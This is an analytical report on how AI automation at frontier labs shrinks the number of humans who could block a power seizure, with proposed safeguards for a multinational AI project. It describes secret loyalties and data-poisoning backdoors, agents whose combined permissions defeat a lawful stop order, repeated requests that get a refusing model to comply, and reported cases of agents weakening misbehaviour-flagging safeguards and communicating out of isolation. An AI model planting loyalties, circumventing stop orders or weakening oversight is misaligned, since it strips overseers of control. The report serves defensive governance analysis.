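AI systems now do much of the work at leading labs, and each job they take over removes a person who might have refused to help with a seizure.

### How much of the labs' work AI does

OpenAI's researchers hand many tasks to agents, AI systems that write code and run experiments by themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the agents succeeded without human help on 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Some of the rise may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

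The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If a researcher works eight hours, agents account for about 85 per cent of the hours, though running time is a poor measure of the quality of the results. Researchers complained about the agents' judgment. According to a report OpenAI published in September, people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in at least once.

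Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude led. That share was 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, and the figures rely partly on its own ratings.

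Automation also extends beyond research. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, measured how much text and code OpenAI's employees produced with the company's AI tools. Between November 2025 and June 2026, output rose more than 50-fold for the median researcher and 13-fold for the median employee in a legal role. The increase in legal roles matters here because a company's lawyers are among the people most likely to recognise an unlawful order.

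A leader still can't run a frontier lab without staff, but that may change quickly. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that AI that fully develops its own successors is less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong.

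### How automation shrinks the colluding group

As AI agents take over more of the work, fewer people see what their colleagues are doing. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Fewer office hours save time, but a colleague who helps to repair an experiment also learns what it is for. OpenAI's agents did especially well at monitoring training runs, succeeding 79 per cent of the time. A person doing that job would be well placed to notice an unauthorised run.

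Suppose that 20 people would see an improper training run, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 88 per cent. If AI agents replace all but three of these people, the chance falls to 27 per cent. Suppose also that one of the remaining three is on secondment and has a 30 per cent chance of reporting, because her government will protect her. The chance of a report then rises to 43 per cent. Among the original 20, the same substitution would raise it only from 88 to 91 per cent, so each person's nationality matters more when few people are left.

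A walkout also stops less work when AI agents do most of it. In the earlier example, a president needed five of 12 specialists to retrain a model, and a limit of four per country left him one short. If agents did enough of the retraining that he needed only one specialist, he would have three to spare. The limit would still help today, because agents make too many mistakes to retrain a frontier model unaided. At OpenAI, they succeeded only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. A plotter would also need such code if he moved a model to unfamiliar computers.

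One instruction can reach every copy of a model. A president who wants a thousand officials to obey an improper order needs each of them to decide to comply, but if he controls a model's training, he can change a thousand copies at once. In the formula for a pair of guards, the copies have a correlation of 1, so a second guard adds no protection.

Copies of a model don't always give the same answer, which can also help a plotter. If a model refuses an improper request 99 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who makes the request 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one copy to agree. A human engineer who refused would remember being asked, but a copy remembers nothing once its session ends unless the lab keeps a record.

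Automation helps the defenders mainly because every instruction to an AI agent can be logged, whereas two department heads can plot in person without leaving a record. If the project sent the logs to several member countries in real time, its leader couldn't delete them. But someone would have to read them. Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and about 50 go to a human reviewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

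### Loyalty in the open and loyalty in secret

An AI workforce is most useful to a plotter if it obeys her instead of the project's rules. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes how AI systems could become openly loyal to one person (a "singular loyalty") before anyone plans a seizure. In its example, a lab builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the company that these would hurt productivity. The system will then carry out unethical orders that are legal, perhaps including an order to make its successor loyal to the chief executive.

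The same report imagines an army that buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with nobody specifying which comes first. In a multinational project, the members could read a model's rules and refuse to approve any that left such a gap. A plotter would therefore have a reason to hide any loyalty built into the model.

A secret loyalty could also spread from one model to the next without further human help. A chief executive could order her AI workers to make the next model secretly loyal to her. That model could pass the loyalty on as it helps to build its successor, and so on until a descendant is used in weapons or government offices. She would need no human accomplice, however many models followed.

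Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish a secret loyalty from a simpler backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, makes it do something harmful. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty works towards its master's goals in any situation, without needing a trigger. They judged that current models lacked the awareness and skill for this but might soon acquire them.

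Planting a backdoor in a model is already practical. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to do this in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those models are small by today's standards, but the number of documents needed hardly grew with model size. One person who can add files to the training data might therefore be able to plant a backdoor alone.

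Finding a model's hidden trigger by asking it questions can be impractical. If the trigger is eight random lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take more than six years.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that a lab restrict and log access to its training systems, check where training data came from, examine the finished model, and monitor it in use. The lab can examine the model by testing its behaviour or searching its weights for suspicious patterns. They consider all four defences underdeveloped.

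An Anthropic experiment shows how much an auditor's access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. The three successes may overstate what auditors could do against a serious plot, because the hidden goal was to please the software that scores answers during training, and the model was not skillfully guarding a dictator's secret. The fourth team's failure suggests that a government that can use a shared model but not inspect it might miss a hidden goal.

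### Five agents and a lawful stop

A seizure can also succeed because of the permissions that agents hold, even if none of them has a hidden loyalty. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) work through an example in which five agents help run a military data centre and the government has lawfully stopped a dangerous AI program. They ask which agents could restart the program.

| Agent | What it may do |
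|---|---|
| Planning | Mark a program as critical |
| Scheduler | Mark a program as critical and create a standby copy |
| Cyber defence | Flag an official who is missing from the command list |
| Identity | Cancel a flagged official's access and extend emergency roles |
| Continuity controller | Restart a critical program that has a standby copy or whose stop order came from a flagged official |

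No agent can defeat the stop order alone. But the scheduler can mark the program as critical and create a standby copy that the stop order doesn't cover, and the continuity controller can then start that copy. Alternatively, the planning agent can mark the program as critical, the cyber defence agent can void the order by flagging the official who gave it, and the continuity controller can then restart the original program.

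Five agents can form 31 groups, counting single agents. Ten of these groups can defeat the stop. Eight contain both the scheduler and the controller, and the other two contain the planning agent, the cyber defence agent and the controller but not the scheduler. None of the agents has to intend to defeat the stop, because each follows its own rules.

The emergency powers in the example cause the same problem for the people who approve them. A different office approves each of the four powers, and none is dangerous alone. But two of the six possible pairs are dangerous, and so is every set of three or more, which makes seven of the 16 possible combinations dangerous. If each member of a joint project reviewed only the permissions of its own team's agents, the members might together approve a dangerous combination, so somebody has to review the full list of permissions.

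Sahoo and Shenk derived these results by hand, without running code or an experiment, and their agents follow fixed rules and don't learn or plan. The example shows what a certain set of permissions allows, not how often real agents would behave this way. The closest real incident they cite is OpenAI's from July 2026, when agents that were supposed to be isolated used shared infrastructure to communicate and pool their discoveries but did not take control of a data centre.

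Splitting permissions among agents gives no protection by itself. In the example, the rules depend on the state of the system, not on which agent acts, so one agent with all of a group's permissions could do whatever the group could. If a chief executive can instruct all five agents, she needs nobody else's agreement, and the smallest colluding group is one person. In the three-permission lab described earlier, three department heads might each give their permission to an agent to handle routine requests. If the chief executive can rewrite the agents' instructions, the smallest colluding group falls from three people to one, even though all three heads keep their jobs.

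Separation of duties helps when a rule depends on who acts. A data centre could forbid an agent from restarting a program if that agent had created the conditions for the restart. An agent with every permission could then no longer defeat the stop alone, though two agents working together still could. To stop a human plotter, the two agents must also answer to people who can't command or replace each other. If Japan's team controlled the scheduler and Germany's the continuity controller, the first route would need both governments to cooperate, provided that neither team could get into the other's agent.

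The most reliable fix in the example is to restrict the restart itself, since every route ends with it. Telling officials that the program is running again doesn't solve the problem, because the controller can restart it each time they stop it. Members of an AI project would have the same problem if they used a kill switch while automatic recovery software kept turning the computers back on. Their stop order should go in a record that no agent can change, and computers that can't read the record should stay off. This would sometimes delay legitimate work. It would also give more power to whoever controls the record, so a president who had captured it could shut down his opponents' systems.

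### Whether the AI systems would refuse

If Claude acted as one of the "many hands", as Anthropic wants, it could be a stronger barrier than human staff. A plotter who needs 200 helpers can find them among 1,000 officials if one in five is willing, but he has none if 1,000 copies of a model all refuse. However, an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others.

In experiments on older Claude models, researchers at Anthropic found that some training carries over to situations unlike those in the training data (Kutasov et al., 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about its constitution and on stories of well-behaved AI systems also helped. When they instead trained a model on cases resembling the test, its test score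 improved but its results in separate audits did not.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gives a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over in certain tests, while Lindsey describes the usual result of many attempts. On this evidence, a project could count on AI refusal as one obstacle among several but shouldn't reduce the number of human key-holders because of it. Each member government also has reason to write its own tests and keep them secret, since a model trained on material resembling a test can do well on that test and badly elsewhere.

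A real plotter would also avoid asking for help with a coup. She could ask one agent to move files to a new data centre, another to update a list of permissions and a third to remove refusals that annoy customers. Like Blair's missile crew, each agent would receive a correctly authorised order with little information about the reason for it. Agents can also weaken a safeguard even when nobody is plotting. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI systems.

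A narrower rule would rely less on a model's judgment. The members could train the model to refuse to copy weights or change whom a model obeys unless it received signed approval from the required number of governments. Ordinary software can check the signatures, so the model wouldn't have to decide whether a president's order was legitimate under American, Dutch or Japanese law. It would still have to recognise when a harmless-looking task amounted to one of the restricted acts.

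None of this helps against a version of the model that a leader has trained not to refuse. Forethought therefore recommends that AI systems used for research refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone bypass security. If those systems did refuse, a plotter would need human engineers to retrain the model, and the engineers' nationalities would matter again.

### The posts that still need people from different countries

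Even a highly automated project could reserve certain decisions for people. Five posts matter most for seizure, and each has its own weakness.

| Post | What its holder can prevent | How a plotter might get past her |
|---|---|---|
| Setting what models obey | An open change of loyalty | Hide the change in routine training |
| Approving copies of the weights | A transfer to other computers | Give a false reason, or take the storage drives |
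| Holding a key | Decryption, or continued running if permission expires | Put pressure on her government |
| Running power and buildings | Continued use of the computers | Send police or soldiers to replace her |
| Auditing | A seizure that depends on secrecy | Withhold evidence or use AI that she can't check |

Key-holders abroad are still the hardest to replace, because the encryption works the same way whether the staff are humans or AI systems. Technicians who run the power supply are in the weakest position. They can shut down a data centre in minutes, but they work on the host's territory, and soldiers can bring their own electricians. A foreign technician is more useful as a witness, because she can tell her government that soldiers have arrived.

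The people who decide what models obey and those who approve copies of the models fall somewhere in between. As with other seconded staff, their refusal matters most if only their own governments can replace them. Both groups could work from their home countries, where a plotter would find it harder to threaten them.

Automation also reduces the harm that nationality quotas do to a project. If AI does most of the research, the project loses less by choosing a slightly weaker head of research to meet a quota.

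But if models improve 1.9 times as fast as they used to, a two-day wait for approval delays as much progress as a wait of almost four days did before. Leaders will want to replace the approvers with software or let them approve requests in batches. The review of AI-written code is already under this pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Such pressure strengthens the case for requiring approval only for rare acts.

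An approver also needs independent advice. Suppose a Dutch key-holder receives a 500-page technical request written by the project's AI and asks the same AI to summarise it. A plotter who controls the model would control both the request and the summary. The key-holder would still have the formal power to refuse, but she would be much less able to tell when she should.

### Auditing without equally capable AI

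A member government could check some things without advanced AI. Its inspectors could count the storage drives, confirm who holds which permissions, visit the data centres and compare power use with the work the project has reported. They could also compare a mathematical fingerprint of the running model with that of the version the members approved. This would reveal an unauthorised change to the weights, but not whether the approved version already had a secret loyalty.

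Finding such a loyalty, or a plot spread across millions of agent transcripts, is much harder. Forethought warns that detection could be very difficult if the project's technology is far ahead of its overseers' technology. A small country can't solve this by sending more inspectors. At ten minutes per transcript, reading the 100,000 that Anthropic's software flags each week would take more than 400 people working 40 hours each.

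METR's recent work at Anthropic is an example of what outsiders can do. About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Anthropic gave them free use of its models, which they mostly used to analyse data. METR wasn't looking for secret loyalties, but it reached its own conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

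The audit had two limits that would matter for a joint project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR saw that evidence, but a government that received only the published report would have to trust METR's judgment of it. The audit also took eleven weeks, and at 1.9 times the old pace, the models improved as much in that time as they once would have in about 21 weeks. If an audit for secret loyalties took as long, it could finish after the project had already used the model to build its successor.

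Member governments could audit the project's newest model with an older, weaker one whose weights they hold and have had time to examine. If they give it the training data, code and logs, it may find a planted instruction that a stronger model without those records would miss. The older model would be less useful if the newer one were skilled enough to disguise its work, so how much weaker it can be depends on how well auditors detect planted loyalties in practice exercises.

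Using the project's own model to audit itself is risky because a loyalty planted in the model might also affect the audit. Suppose three governments each run an audit that has a 50 per cent chance of missing a planted loyalty. All three would miss it 12.5 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, but 50 per cent of the time if they all used the same model and it missed the same things each time. Members would do better to use models from different developers, even if some are weaker.

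A small country could share the cost of auditing with others through a joint office that had its own computers and chose its own models. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The members of a multinational project could write that level of access into the treaty, including access to the kind of evidence that METR could not publish. If the project's leader withheld that access, the key-holders could refuse to renew the model's permission to run.
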